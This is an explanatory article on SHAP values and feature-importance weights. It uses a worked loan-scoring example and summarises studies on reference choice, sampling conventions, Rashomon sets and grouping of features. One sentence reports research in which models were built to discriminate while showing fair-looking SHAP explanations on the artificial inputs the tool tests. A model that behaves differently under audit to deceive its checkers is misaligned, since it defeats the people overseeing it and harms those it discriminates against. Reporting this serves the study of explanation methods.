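| Model reliance | Error after scrambling ÷ error before | Ratio, with 1 for no reliance | No |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | Average size of the contribution to the output | Output units | No |

Averaging also combines the size of an effect with the number of people it affects. Suppose a recent bankruptcy adds 30 points to the risk of the 2% of applicants who have one and barely changes anyone else's. Its average effect is about 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. If applying online instead of at a branch moves every score up or down by 1 point, its average effect is 1 point, and it ranks above bankruptcy. Yet a 1-point change alters the decision only for people within a point of the threshold, while 30 points would raise a typical approved applicant's risk from 10% to 40%.

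Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, found the same pattern in two real datasets. One of their models used American census data from 1994 to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by mean absolute SHAP value, at 0.73, but were among the three largest contributions for only 20% of people. Hours worked had a much lower mean, 0.43, but was in the top three for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by mean but second by range (the gap between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values), because a few people had extreme losses.

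The other model used health-survey data to predict risk of death. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range. When the researchers left out extreme cases by measuring from the 5th to the 95th percentile, only the white cell count still ranked high. So it probably mattered for a sizeable group of people, whereas the red cell count may have mattered for only a few.

A low average can therefore hide a strong effect on a subgroup, such as older patients or those with a particular illness. Breaking down the average by group helps if the analyst knows which group to look at. In the loan example, the average effect of bankruptcy is 0.6 over all applicants but 30 among those who have been bankrupt.

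Okeson and colleagues then showed seven experienced developers the usual ranking alone, followed by the same ranking alongside three others. After seeing the other rankings, the developers were less sure of what the model had learned, which the researchers counted as a success. One participant said the extra charts had "broadened my confidence intervals", but several worried about how long the comparison would take. The study was small, and everyone saw the charts in the same order. The participants were also developers, who have more time to examine a model than a loan officer has for one application.

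A beeswarm plot shows a dot for each person, so it keeps much of the information that an average loses. In the mortality model in *Explainable AI for Trees*, the dots for many medical tests stretch far to the right, towards higher risk, even when the test has a short bar in the average chart. Rare large effects always increased risk. Abnormal test results could make an early death much more likely, but nothing made an unusually long life more likely to a similar degree.

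Even an average of exactly zero doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model in which one feature has a SHAP value of zero for every case in the data, although the output clearly depends on it. Common versions of SHAP score invented combinations of values, and this model's outputs for those combinations cancel the feature's real effect. Such an exact cancellation is unlikely to arise by accident, but a bank that wants to drop a feature can easily guard against it by shuffling every column separately and then calculating the SHAP values on the shuffled data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a small average calculated this way justifies dropping the feature.

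### "Payment history: 35%"

In its FAQ, FICO (2026) describes its published percentages, such as 35% for payment history, as the relative importance of each category. "Relative importance" could refer to almost any of the measures in the table above.

It is tempting to read the 35% as a share of someone's points, so that a person with a score of 700 would owe 245 of them to payment history. A small example shows why a general weight doesn't work like that. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants and uses the three-feature model from the loan example:

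- Eighty match the typical approved applicant on every feature and score 10%.
- Ten have high debt and a new account but no missed payments. They score 18%, with +4 for each of the two features.
- Ten are like the applicant with the 40% score, with +16, +10 and +4.

The mean absolute SHAP values are 1.6 for missed payments, 1.4 for debt and 0.8 for the new account. The bank could publish these as percentages of their total, which are 42%, 37% and 21%.

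Nobody's score divides up in those proportions. For the applicant with the 40% score, the shares are 53%, 33% and 13%. For the ten people with no missed payments, they are 0%, 50% and 50%. The other eighty have no gap to explain. If ten of those eighty were replaced by people like the applicant, the published weight for missed payments would rise to 47%, even though the model hadn't changed.

FICO's 35% weight for payment history also doesn't distinguish between kinds of missed payment, although FICO notes that a recent one can do more damage than several from long ago. Like most weights, it doesn't show whether the factor raised or lowered a particular person's score.

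A bank could add a direction to an importance weight by stating that missed payments raise the risk. That is safe for a feature that always moves the predicted risk in the same direction. For other features, a single direction may be wrong for some people, and even where it is right, the size of the effect can vary. In the mortality model in *Explainable AI for Trees*, a blood-pressure reading of 180 affected the predicted risk differently depending on the patient's age.

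### Equally accurate models, different rankings

In the near-copy example, one bank could train a model that relies only on missed payments, and another could train one that relies only on late-payment letters. Both would be about equally accurate, but the first model's weights would be 6 and 0, and the second's would be 0 and 6. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

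Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, measured how much a feature's importance can vary among models whose error is close to the best they could find. The models predicted reoffending from a well-known set of criminal records. They rescaled the permutation importances so that each model's top feature had a value of 1. Among small decision trees, the importance of two yes-or-no features about prior offences ranged from 0 to 1, so the most important feature in one good tree could be irrelevant in another. The two features overlap in meaning, which probably explains part of the spread. The kind of model also mattered. For one of the two features, most of the trees gave values near 0 or near 1, while a collection that also included neural networks and boosted trees mostly gave values between 0.25 and 0.6.

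*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the ranking of variables by importance in the single best tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 nearly optimal trees. Agreement ranges from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). It was −0.22 for a banking dataset, an extreme case, and around 0.7 for several others. When the best 100 trees were used instead of the best one, agreement for the banking dataset rose to 0.64.

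Fisher and colleagues propose reporting a range, which they call model class reliance. It runs from the lowest to the highest model reliance among all models of a chosen type that are nearly as accurate as a benchmark. If the top of the range is low, analysts can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy, whichever of these models they choose. If the bottom is high, all of these models rely heavily on the feature.

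An importance weight can correctly describe how much the bank's own model relies on a variable, which is what an auditor of the model needs. But one model's ranking can't support the claim that missed payments are the main predictor of default among borrowers. The ranking may also change when the bank retrains the model, even if the model's accuracy stays the same.

### What the weights are good for

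Importance weights suit questions about the model as a whole. An auditor can use them to see whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as sex or race. A low weight doesn't rule this out, because another column may carry the same information. Fisher and colleagues therefore included possible stand-ins for race and sex when they studied COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending. They couldn't inspect the system itself, so they examined a range of models that predicted its scores fairly well. They concluded that race, sex and their possible stand-ins were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their models relied on those features as much as COMPAS did.

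Weights can also expose leaked inputs, which contain information that won't be available when the model makes its prediction. If a loan model is almost perfect and nearly all its accuracy comes from a column called "sent to collections", someone probably filled in that column after the borrowers defaulted. The model will fail on new applicants, for whom the column is still empty.

Developers can find faulty inputs in a similar way. One developer interviewed by Okeson and colleagues looked more closely at diastolic blood pressure after seeing how often it was among the top three features. A group of patients had unrealistic readings below 20, so the values were probably missing or mistyped.

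Analysts can also divide a model's error, instead of its output, among the features. *Explainable AI for Trees* applies this to a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. The researchers deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the part attributed to one of the rooms changed sharply. The same method uncovered two problems the researchers had not introduced: a temporary fault in the electronic records, and a feature for an irregular heartbeat that gradually became misleading as technology and staffing changed.

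A bank can also use weights to decide which data to collect or to measure more carefully. To find out whether it could do without a feature, it should train a new model without that feature, because shuffling only shows how much the existing model relies on it. For example, a new model could do almost as well if the bank removed either missed payments or late-payment letters and kept the other.

A feature's importance also depends on what else the bank records. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) studied a FICO dataset of about 10,000 credit lines. The share of a borrower's accounts with a balance looked important when it was the only feature, but not after they added others. A risk score from outside agencies, which banks often buy, remained important in every nearly optimal model. But the best model was only 71% accurate. When the researchers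 allowed for an unrecorded feature and accepted 68% accuracy, they calculated that models without the purchased score could also qualify. They conclude that more understandable features could easily replace the score. That seems too confident, since the calculation allows for a replacement, such as income, but doesn't identify one.

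## Compared with whom or what is the prediction being explained?

The applicant's bars of +16, +10 and +4 compare her with a typical approved applicant, who has no missed payments, low debt and an old account. A loan officer could just as reasonably compare her with a borrower the officer remembers, who also had missed payments but had low debt and an old account. The model gives that borrower a score of 20%.

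The calculation now starts at 20% instead of 10%. Both people have missed payments, so switching that feature changes nothing. Switching the debt adds 16 percentage points, whether it comes before the new account (from 20% to 36%) or after it (from 24% to 40%). The new account adds 4 percentage points either way.

| Reference | Reference score | M | D | N | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical approved applicant | 10% | +16 | +10 | +4 | 30 |
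| Borrower with missed payments | 20% | 0 | +16 | +4 | 20 |

Missed payments were the leading reason before and now have no bar, although the model and the applicant are the same. The zero means only that missed payments don't distinguish these two people. An officer who saw the new bars without knowing whom the applicant was compared with could easily conclude that missed payments had no effect on the applicant's score.

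SHAP values explain why a prediction differs from a reference value, such as why it is 40% rather than 10%. Kumar and colleagues connect this with research in the social sciences, which finds that people normally explain why one thing happened rather than another. In conversation the comparison can go unstated, because both people know what they expected, but someone reading a chart may have a different comparison in mind from the one the software uses. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference. A student with a B+ probably wants to know why it wasn't an A−, so the right comparison is with work that got an A−. Pliatsika (2026), in *We need to explain our explanations*, mentions the 15-year risk of death of a 75-year-old man. If he were compared with the general population, his age would presumably dominate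 the chart, and his doctor already knows that age raises the risk. A comparison with other men of his age is more useful.

### From one person to a group

Most software compares a case with each member of a group and averages the resulting bars. If half the group are typical approved applicants and half are like the borrower with missed payments, the applicant's bars are +8, +13 and +4, and debt is now the leading reason.

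These bars add up to 25 points, the gap between the group's mean score of 15% and the applicant's 40%. The total is 5 points lower than before because the reference score rose from 10% to 15%. Pliatsika states this as a general rule for any two groups. The rule determines only the total, so individual bars can move in opposite directions. Here the bar for missed payments fell by 8 points and the bar for debt rose by 3.

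The signs can change too. Suppose an applicant with high debt and a new account but no missed payments scores 18%. The explanation shows two bars of +4, for the debt and the new account, when this person is compared with the typical approved applicant, but a single bar of −22, for the clean payment record, when the comparison is with the applicant who scored 40%.

Many charts use all past cases as the reference. In the bank with 100 applicants from the discussion of importance weights, the mean score is 13.8%, which no applicant has. Ten of the 100 are exactly like the applicant with the 40% score. Her bars are all zero when she is compared with those ten, which lowers her average bars to +15, +8 and +3.2. Leaving those ten out makes each bar a ninth longer.

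Merrick and Taly found a similar effect in data from Lending Club, an American lending website. Their model gave a high-income borrower a 28% chance of default. They assumed that the lender accepts only 15% of applications, so comparing the borrower with all applications mostly means comparing them with other rejected ones. In that comparison, recently opened accounts contributed +10 percentage points, and credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio contributed nothing. When the borrower was compared only with accepted applications, recently opened accounts contributed +11 points and the other three features +2, +2 and +3. The contributions added up to 9 points more in the second comparison because the mean score was 5% for accepted applications and 14% for all applications. Merrick and Taly say that the comparison with all applications would mislead people into thinking the three features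 were unimportant. That is fair, although the officer would have seen from either chart that recently opened accounts were the main reason.

A feature that most of the group shares tends to get a short bar, which can matter a great deal to an auditor. Merrick and Taly imagine a moving company whose model recommends only men who are good at lifting. Of the applicants, 90% are men and half are good lifters. A man who is a good lifter scores 1 against a mean of 0.5, and a standard calculation gives 0.45 to lifting and 0.05 to being male. If the reference were a woman who is a good lifter, being male would get the whole 1 point and lifting would get nothing, which would immediately expose the sex discrimination.

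Averaging over a group can also hide a feature that raises the prediction against some references and lowers it against others. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. The hour of the day contributed 3 on average, yet it had the largest contribution of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual references. Its contributions nearly cancelled out, presumably because some reference hours were busier than the explained one and others quieter.

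One remedy is to group the references that produce similar bars and show an average for each group. Merrick and Taly did this for a well-educated person whose predicted chance of a high income was surprisingly low, at about 6%. More than half of the references were people with similarly low predictions, so there was almost no difference to explain. Against a group with a mean prediction of 67%, marital status lowered the person's prediction by 28 points, and education and family relationship lowered it by 15 each. Against a small group with a mean of 99%, the absence of capital gains lowered it by 70. Each comparison makes sense on its own, but a loan officer is unlikely to have time to read five charts per applicant.

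### Filling in the unknown features

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of SHAP with fraud analysts and classify the versions by where they get values for the unknown features. The table applies the main conventions, plus a causal one, to the case where only the applicant's missed payments are known.

| Convention | Values used for her debt |
|---|---|
| Fixed | One chosen value, such as the typical approved applicant's debt |
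| Uniform | Every possible amount, with equal weight |
| Marginal | The debts of everyone in the reference group |
| Conditional | The debts of people who also have missed payments |
| Causal | The debts people would have if something made them miss payments |
| Counterfactual | The debts of cases with a different result, such as a score low enough for approval |

Fixed reference values are simple, but somebody has to choose them. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), a paper on neural networks, describes setting every feature to zero as standard practice. If the data scientist has rescaled each feature to average zero, the reference is an average case. Otherwise, it may be a newborn with no income and no missed payments. Average values also have a drawback, which *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates with a person of average height and weight.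 Both features get a Shapley value of zero, however much the model relies on them.

Uniform sampling gives rare values as much weight as common ones. When Merrick and Taly applied it to the well-educated person with the low predicted income, nearly the whole explanation was the lack of capital gains. More than 90% of people in the data have none, but almost every reference drawn this way had some.

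Marginal sampling can produce unrealistic combinations of values, which makes deliberate deception possible. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who designed models that discriminated illegally against real people but behaved differently on the artificial combinations that KernelSHAP tests, so the resulting charts made the models look fair.

Conditional sampling needs people who match the applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if no one else shares any of her feature values, every feature gets an equal bar. Suppose her exact debt appears nowhere else in the data. She is then the only match, so knowing her debt is enough to give her final score. If the same is true of every feature, whichever one comes first in the order gets the whole gap, and averaging over all orders makes the bars equal. With three features and a gap of 30 points, each would get 10, whatever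 the model does. Analysts can count people with nearly the same debt as matches, but the bars then depend on how close a match they require.

Under the counterfactual convention, one can either search for altered versions of the applicant that would get the desired score or use real cases whose scores are already in the desired range. The second approach is much like Merrick and Taly's comparison with accepted applications.

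The names of these conventions can confuse even specialists. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) uses "interventional" to mean marginal and "observational" to mean conditional. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), "interventional" refers to the causal convention. A technical note that contains only the word "interventional" could therefore mean either the marginal or the causal convention.

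### A bar for a feature the model ignores

A model that uses only one input shows how much the convention can matter. Suppose it gives borrowers with missed payments a score of 30% and everyone else 10%. Half of all borrowers have missed payments, so the mean score is 20%. The bank also records late-payment letters, which the model doesn't use, and exactly the same borrowers have received them. The borrower whose score is being explained has missed payments and received letters.

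| What is known | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| Missed payments | 30% | 30% |
| Letters | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

The two conventions give different scores only when the letters alone are known. Under marginal sampling, the value for missed payments is drawn from all borrowers, so the score stays at 20%. Under conditional sampling, it is drawn from people who received letters, all of whom missed payments, so the score is 30%. Averaging over the two orders gives missed payments +10 percentage points and letters 0 under the marginal convention, but +5 each under the conditional one. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example with the same structure.

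Under the causal convention, the value an ignored feature gets depends on how it is related to the feature in use. Letters are sent because of missed payments and don't cause them, so letters get 0. If the ignored feature were instead job loss, and everyone who lost a job then missed payments, job loss would get +5 for its indirect effect. To use this convention, the bank has to know which features affect which.

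An attribution like the +5 for letters could mislead an auditor. In another version of Merrick and Taly's moving company example, the model recommends all men and no women, and ignores lifting ability. All the good lifters among the applicants are men. For a man who is a good lifter, conditional sampling gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, so an auditor might conclude that the company cares about strength as much as sex. Marginal sampling gives 0.10 to being male and nothing to lifting.

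### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues think marginal sampling is correct. They treat the model's inputs as the causes of its output, regardless of what causes debt and missed payments in the world. To find out what an input does, one sets it to a value and leaves the other inputs unchanged. Typing a number into the "letters" field doesn't make anybody miss a payment, so there is no reason to change the missed payments as well. On this view, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the wrong averages and then used the right ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve the software by making it match the definition.

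They also ran experiments with linear models, where they took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. Marginal sampling came much closer to this than conditional sampling did, but that formula is exactly what marginal sampling computes for a linear model. The experiments therefore show that the software works and that the two conventions differ, but not which convention is right.

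Sundararajan and Najmi also want unused features to get zero, but they favour a single, deliberately chosen reference. They point out that it can match the applicant on things she can't change, such as age, so that the bars cover only what she can change. This is helpful for advice, but if the model penalises people for their age and the reference is the same age as the applicant, the bars won't show it.

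Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that both conventions are useful. Marginal values are true to the model in that they reflect how it turns inputs into a score, while conditional values are true to the data in that they also reflect how the features are related to one another. The two are the same if the features are independent.

Chen and colleagues use Lending Club data to illustrate what it means for an explanation to be true to the model. They trained a simple model of default and ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value. Then they replaced up to ten features with their averages, one at a time from the top of the ranking. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result also follows partly from the definition, because on the model's log-odds scale the marginal value is the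 change from setting a feature to its average. Even so, it shows why conditional values are a poor guide for a refused applicant, since they give some credit to features that could change without affecting the score.

One test of whether explanations are true to the data used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model kept only a few genes from each group of similar ones. Conditional values, which spread the credit over similar genes, identified more of the 40 than marginal values did, so a researcher choosing genes for further tests would prefer them. But a different type of model, which itself spreads weight over similar genes, did about as well with marginal values. It took seconds to fit, whereas part of the conditional calculation took six hours.

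Suppose that, in the example with the letters, a second model ignores missed payments and uses letters instead, but gives every borrower the same score as the first model. Under the marginal convention, the borrower's bars change from +10 for missed payments and 0 for letters to 0 and +10. Under the conditional convention, they stay at +5 and +5. An officer who needs to know whether an error in the missed-payments field affected the score needs the marginal bars, because the error can change only the first model's score. A risk analyst who wants to know which records carry information about default is better off with the conditional bars.

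Conditional values can also help an auditor who suspects that a model is using stand-ins for a feature the bank left out, such as race. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index, and conditional sampling still gave that feature some credit because it is correlated with waist size and other inputs. They add that simply checking correlations can also reveal stand-ins. The bars also depend on which columns the analyst lists. If the analyst added another exact copy of the missed-payments column, the borrower's two bars of +5 would become three of +3.3.

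For a loan officer or a fraud analyst, marginal sampling or a fixed reference is usually the better choice. They work with the score this model produced, and they will probably assume that every feature on the chart contributed to it.

### Two lists of reasons for one refusal

An organisation can settle on a convention and a reference group and still get conflicting explanations. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP twice on a neural network's confident refusal of one credit applicant and got two top-three lists with no features in common. The first list was the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. The second was savings, the status of the current account and credit history.

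The runs differed mainly in the random sample of 100 past cases used as the reference, a size that SHAP's tutorials often use. The software may also have drawn different subsets of features, which the researchers couldn't fully control. They chose the example to make a point, and a complete change in the top three is extreme. But they found substantial disagreement across four datasets and several types of model, even when the model was confident. On the larger datasets, repeating the explanation usually caused more disagreement than retraining the model did.

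Summarising the past cases as a few weighted clusters made the results more consistent between runs. But they could differ sharply from results based on the full data, because the clusters are in effect a different reference. Always using the same random sample would have a similar drawback. Two officers would see the same chart for an applicant, but that chart could still be unusual.

A larger sample of reference cases makes the explanation more reliable but slower to compute. On one credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours to explain 9,000 cases with 100 references each. That is roughly ten seconds per case, which is too slow for checking card payments as they happen. For a disputed loan, a bank would easily have time for several runs. If the leading reason changes between runs, the loan officer shouldn't present it to the applicant as the reason.

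### The Shapley Card

Pliatsika argues that an explanation is not fully defined mathematically until someone states its purpose. The bars in a SHAP chart depend on the reference, the convention for unknown features, the output being explained and how the features are grouped. Changing any of these changes the question being answered.

One of Pliatsika's examples is an invented survival show that sorts candidates into "no", "maybe" and "yes". Men with middling muscle mass get "maybe", but women with the same muscle mass also have to be tall enough. A woman with middling muscle mass who is slightly too short gets "no", and her agent asks why she didn't get "maybe". With SHAP's default settings and the whole population as the reference, muscle mass is the most important feature. When Pliatsika compares her only with people who got "maybe", and explains the "maybe" result specifically, muscle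 mass contributes nothing and gender is the main reason. This answers the agent's question, because under the show's rules a man with the same muscle mass would have got "maybe". The example changes both the reference and the result being explained, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the reference.

In a second example, she changes only the reference. A model predicts whether a 28-year-old federal employee with an associate's degree (a two-year college qualification) earns more than $50,000. The employee's education matters much more when she is compared with full-time federal employees who have at least that degree than when she is compared with the whole population.

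Pliatsika considers two objections. The first is that a single standard method would be easier to understand and make models easier to compare. She replies that a standard method commits everyone to the same question, which may not be the reader's. The second is that full knowledge of causes would leave only one correct explanation. She replies that someone would still have to choose the reference and the output.

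Her reply about causes is convincing, but the case for standards is stronger than she acknowledges. An officer who reads dozens of files a day can't choose a new reference for each, and would soon lose track if colleagues chose different ones. A bank can set one reference for each job, such as approved applicants for loan officers, and state it on every chart.

Pliatsika proposes making such choices visible with a Shapley Card, a short form that accompanies the chart. Her sample cards contain entries like "MLP Classifier" and "Assume: Independence", which would mean little to most officers. The right-hand column below gives suggested plain wording for the loan applicant.

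| Field | What it records | Wording for the loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended context | Why somebody made the explanation | To help you check this score |
| Explicand | The case explained | This applicant |
| Model | The type of model and its inputs | The bank's loan model |
| Target | The output explained | Her estimated chance of default |
| Reference | The comparison | A typical approved applicant, at 10% |
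| Attributes | How features are grouped into bars | Missed payments, debt, new account |
| Assumptions | How the software fills in unknown features | Only features the model uses can have a bar |
| Other | The method of approximation and its error | These figures are exact |

The officer most needs the reference and its score, because the bars can't be interpreted without the reference. The target comes next, since people easily mistake an explanation of the score for an explanation of the decision. Stating the purpose helps prevent misuse, such as putting a chart made for checking data in a letter to the applicant. The officer needs to know only the practical consequence of the assumptions, and the error matters when it is large enough to change the order of the bars. The type of model and the name of the algorithm can stay in the technical file.

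Most of this fits in a caption: "This applicant's estimated chance of default is 40%, compared with 10% for a typical approved applicant. The bars divide this 30-point difference among the features. A feature that is the same for both has no bar, even if it affects the model's predictions."

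## Which inputs should count as one reason?

SHAP divides the gap between two scores among the columns the analyst supplies, but the people who read the results often think in larger or different units. To a loan officer, high debt is one reason to worry about an applicant, however many columns the bank uses to record it.

Suppose the bank records the applicant's debt twice, once from a credit bureau and once from the application form. Both figures are high, and the model treats a high figure in either column as high debt. She still scores 40%, and the typical approved applicant still scores 10%. But the bars of +16, +10 and +4 become:

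- missed payments: +18
- debt (credit bureau): +4
- debt (application form): +4
- new account: +4

Debt's total has fallen from 10 to 8, and each debt bar now only ties with the bar for the new account. An officer looking for the second most important reason would find three bars tied for second.

### One debt, two columns

The new account adds 4 points in every order, so the calculation needs only the six orders of the other three columns. D1 is the credit bureau's figure and D2 is the figure from the form.

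| Order | M adds | D1 adds | D2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, D1, D2 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| M, D2, D1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| D1, M, D2 | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| D2, M, D1 | 22 | 0 | 4 |
| D1, D2, M | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| D2, D1, M | 22 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 18 | 4 | 4 |

Whichever debt column comes second adds nothing, because the model already has one high debt figure, so the two columns share the credit. Their total shrinks because missed payments add 22 points when they follow a debt column and only 10 when they don't. Missed payments follow debt in half of the orders when there is one debt column, but they follow at least one debt column in two thirds of the orders when there are two, which moves 2 points from debt to missed payments.

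More columns make the effect larger. If the bank recorded the debt in five such columns, missed payments would get +20 and each debt column +1.2. The new account, at +4, would then have the second-longest bar on the chart.

The bank could also change the leading reason by duplicating the missed-payments column instead of the debt column. Each missed-payments column would get +7 and debt would get +12, so debt would have the longest bar even though the two missed-payments bars add up to 14.

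All of these charts satisfy the four axioms, which determine how to divide the credit among the players but not what should count as a player.

How much an extra column matters depends on the model. If the model ignored the application form, the form's debt figure would get no bar and the other bars would stay at +16, +10 and +4. The officer can't tell from the chart which kind of model the bank has. If a column contained an error, the officer would also need to know whether the model had the same information from somewhere else. In the example, correcting only the credit bureau's figure would leave the score at 40%, because the form would still show high debt.

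### Where the extra columns come from

Ordinary data preparation can have an effect similar to entering the same debt twice. Most models need numbers, so analysts often turn a category into several yes-or-no columns, one for each possible value, which is called one-hot encoding. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the example of a medical model with the columns "smoker=yes" and "smoker=no". A non-smoker's low risk of lung cancer could produce two long bars in a SHAP chart, one for being a non-smoker and one for not being a smoker. Or one bar could be long and the other short, which would look odd to a doctor.

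Switching these columns one at a time also creates records of people who both smoke and don't smoke, and the model's scores for those records affect the bars. Pliatsika recommends mapping such columns back to one feature, so the software always changes them together.

Age is hard to explain when a model uses both the exact number and a set of age groups. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a study of a tool for child-welfare staff, found that an age group could have a large contribution while the child's age in years did not. Staff could reasonably wonder whether age mattered.

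Merging categories has the opposite effect, because it reduces the number of columns. Analysts often combine racial groups into "other" when they have too few people in each. A bar for "other" then does not show how the model would treat any one of those groups if they were coded separately.

Ratios are harder to handle. A lender's model might use debt, income and the ratio of debt to income. Changing only the debt would make the ratio wrong. The ratio also depends as much on income as on debt, so adding its bar to either one would be arbitrary. A single bar for all three columns avoids this, but it doesn't show whether the problem is a large debt or a small income.

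Repeated measurements can produce many short bars. A model may use an applicant's month-end bank balances for the last twelve months, which will usually be similar. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) suggest splitting such a series into stretches of time. The officer could then see one bar for the last three months and another for the nine months before, which would help to distinguish a recent problem from an old one.

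Blood pressure has two readings, systolic (when the heart contracts) and diastolic (between beats). Pliatsika mentions combining them, since treatment usually changes both. That suits a doctor deciding whether to treat high blood pressure, but a doctor interested in the difference between the readings might prefer separate bars.

### Adding up the bars or grouping the columns

The bank could produce a single debt bar by calculating the four bars and adding the two for debt, which gives +8. Or it could treat the two debt columns as one player, so that the software always switches both at once. The formula is the same, with groups in place of features, and debt gets its original +10.

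The two methods differ because the first includes two orders in which missed payments come between the debt columns, and missed payments add 22 points in both. Grouping the debt columns removes those two orders. In the four that remain, missed payments add 10 points twice and 22 points twice, for an average of 16.

Jullum and colleagues prove that the two totals agree when two conditions hold. First, the groups must not interact, so the model's output is a sum of separate parts, one for each group. Second, the groups must be statistically independent. The second condition is needed because their method uses the conditional value function. With a fixed reference, as in the loan example, the first condition is enough. The example does not meet that condition because missed payments and debt have a joint effect of 12 points.

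An interaction between one column from each of two groups does not make the totals differ, because both methods give each group half of the joint effect. In simulations with a linear model, Jullum and colleagues found that correlation between the groups widened the gap, but adding such interactions did not. They write that real data rarely meet their two conditions.

Adding up some bars also leaves the others unchanged. In the example, missed payments keep their +18, although they would get +16 if debt were treated as one player. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) makes this point about one-hot columns and shows, in an artificial example, that adding up their contributions can even give a category a contribution with the wrong sign.

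In an earlier version of their work, *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün, 2021), they trained a model on real census records with four features: marital status, type of employer, race and education. Adding up the values for a feature's columns and treating those columns as a group gave different rankings for 10% of 5,000 people. For one person, education looked important by the first method and unimportant by the second. The share would vary with the data and the model, but an error in one case out of ten is too common for a bank to ignore if it gives people ranked reasons.

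*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up the columns' attributions a "common misconception" and recommends the Owen value instead. The Owen value treats each group of columns as one player, then divides the group's share among its columns. To do this, it counts only the orders in which a group's columns stay together.

| Method | M | D1 | D2 | Debt in total | N |
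|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate columns, then added up | 18 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Debt as one player | 16 | – | – | 10 | 4 |
| Owen value | 16 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 4 |

The Owen value would suit a chart that shows one debt bar and lets the officer open it to see the columns. The total stays at 10 either way.

*Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) shows that the uniqueness theorem also holds for groups. So the bank has good grounds for calculating the debt bar by grouping inputs, but it still has to decide which ones belong in the group.

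Grouping also greatly reduces the computing needed. If the bank puts fifty features into five groups, the exact calculation needs only 32 subsets, although the chart is less detailed.

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features by meaning or by how strongly they depend on one another, and say that there is no gold standard. They illustrate grouping by meaning with a model of car-insurance claims, whose 23 features they put into three groups: personal information, track record and information about the car. For a man with ten points on his driving record and a licence that had been revoked in the last seven years, track record substantially raised the predicted chance of a claim, a result that a claims specialist could understand at once.

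The personal information group is less helpful. It includes age, sex, income, marital status, distance to work and number of children who drive. It has the largest bar for a single mother of four who drives 27 miles to work and has two children who drive. Jullum and colleagues find this unsurprising, given the commute and the young drivers. But the bar would look the same if her sex or marital status had raised the prediction instead. Features in a group can also cancel out. If a long commute added 8 points and the driver's age subtracted 8, their combined bar would be zero.

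### Features designed with their users

Grouping can't help much if the features make no sense to the reader. Zytek, Liu and colleagues worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A linear regression model, among the easiest kinds to explain, used 461 features to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. SHAP calculated how much each feature contributed to the score.

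The screeners still found parts of the display confusing. It listed hundreds of features, many with almost no effect, so the researchers reduced the default list to ten. They replaced "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings". They also used the terms "risk factors" and "protective factors", because "positive" was a confusing label for a contribution that meant a higher risk of harm to the child.

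The researchers merged the overlapping age columns and added up their contributions. This was reasonable for their model because a linear regression is a simple sum, so the total is the same as if the columns were treated as one player, at least with a fixed reference or marginal sampling. The same method could give a wrong total at a bank that uses boosted trees.

The display showed "2 parents have missing date-of-birth" as lowering the risk, and a screener could not imagine why it would be protective. Perhaps agencies have fuller records on families they have dealt with before, so a missing date indicates less past contact. But the screener could not tell this from the bar.

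*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that a feature may need, based on this project and four others. The table gives five, with examples for the loan officer.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Uses words or codes the reader knows | "Missed payments" instead of "x12" |
| Human-worded | Says it as the reader would | "Has no savings account" instead of "savings account: false" |
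| Understandable | Refers to something the reader can reason about | Debt in dollars instead of the logarithm of debt |
| Meaningful | Has a plausible connection with the outcome | Missed payments instead of the make of a phone |
| Trackable | Leads back to the original records | Missed payments with their dates and lenders |

A feature may have some of these properties and lack others. For example, the missing dates of birth are readable and understandable, but the screener saw no plausible connection between them and risk.

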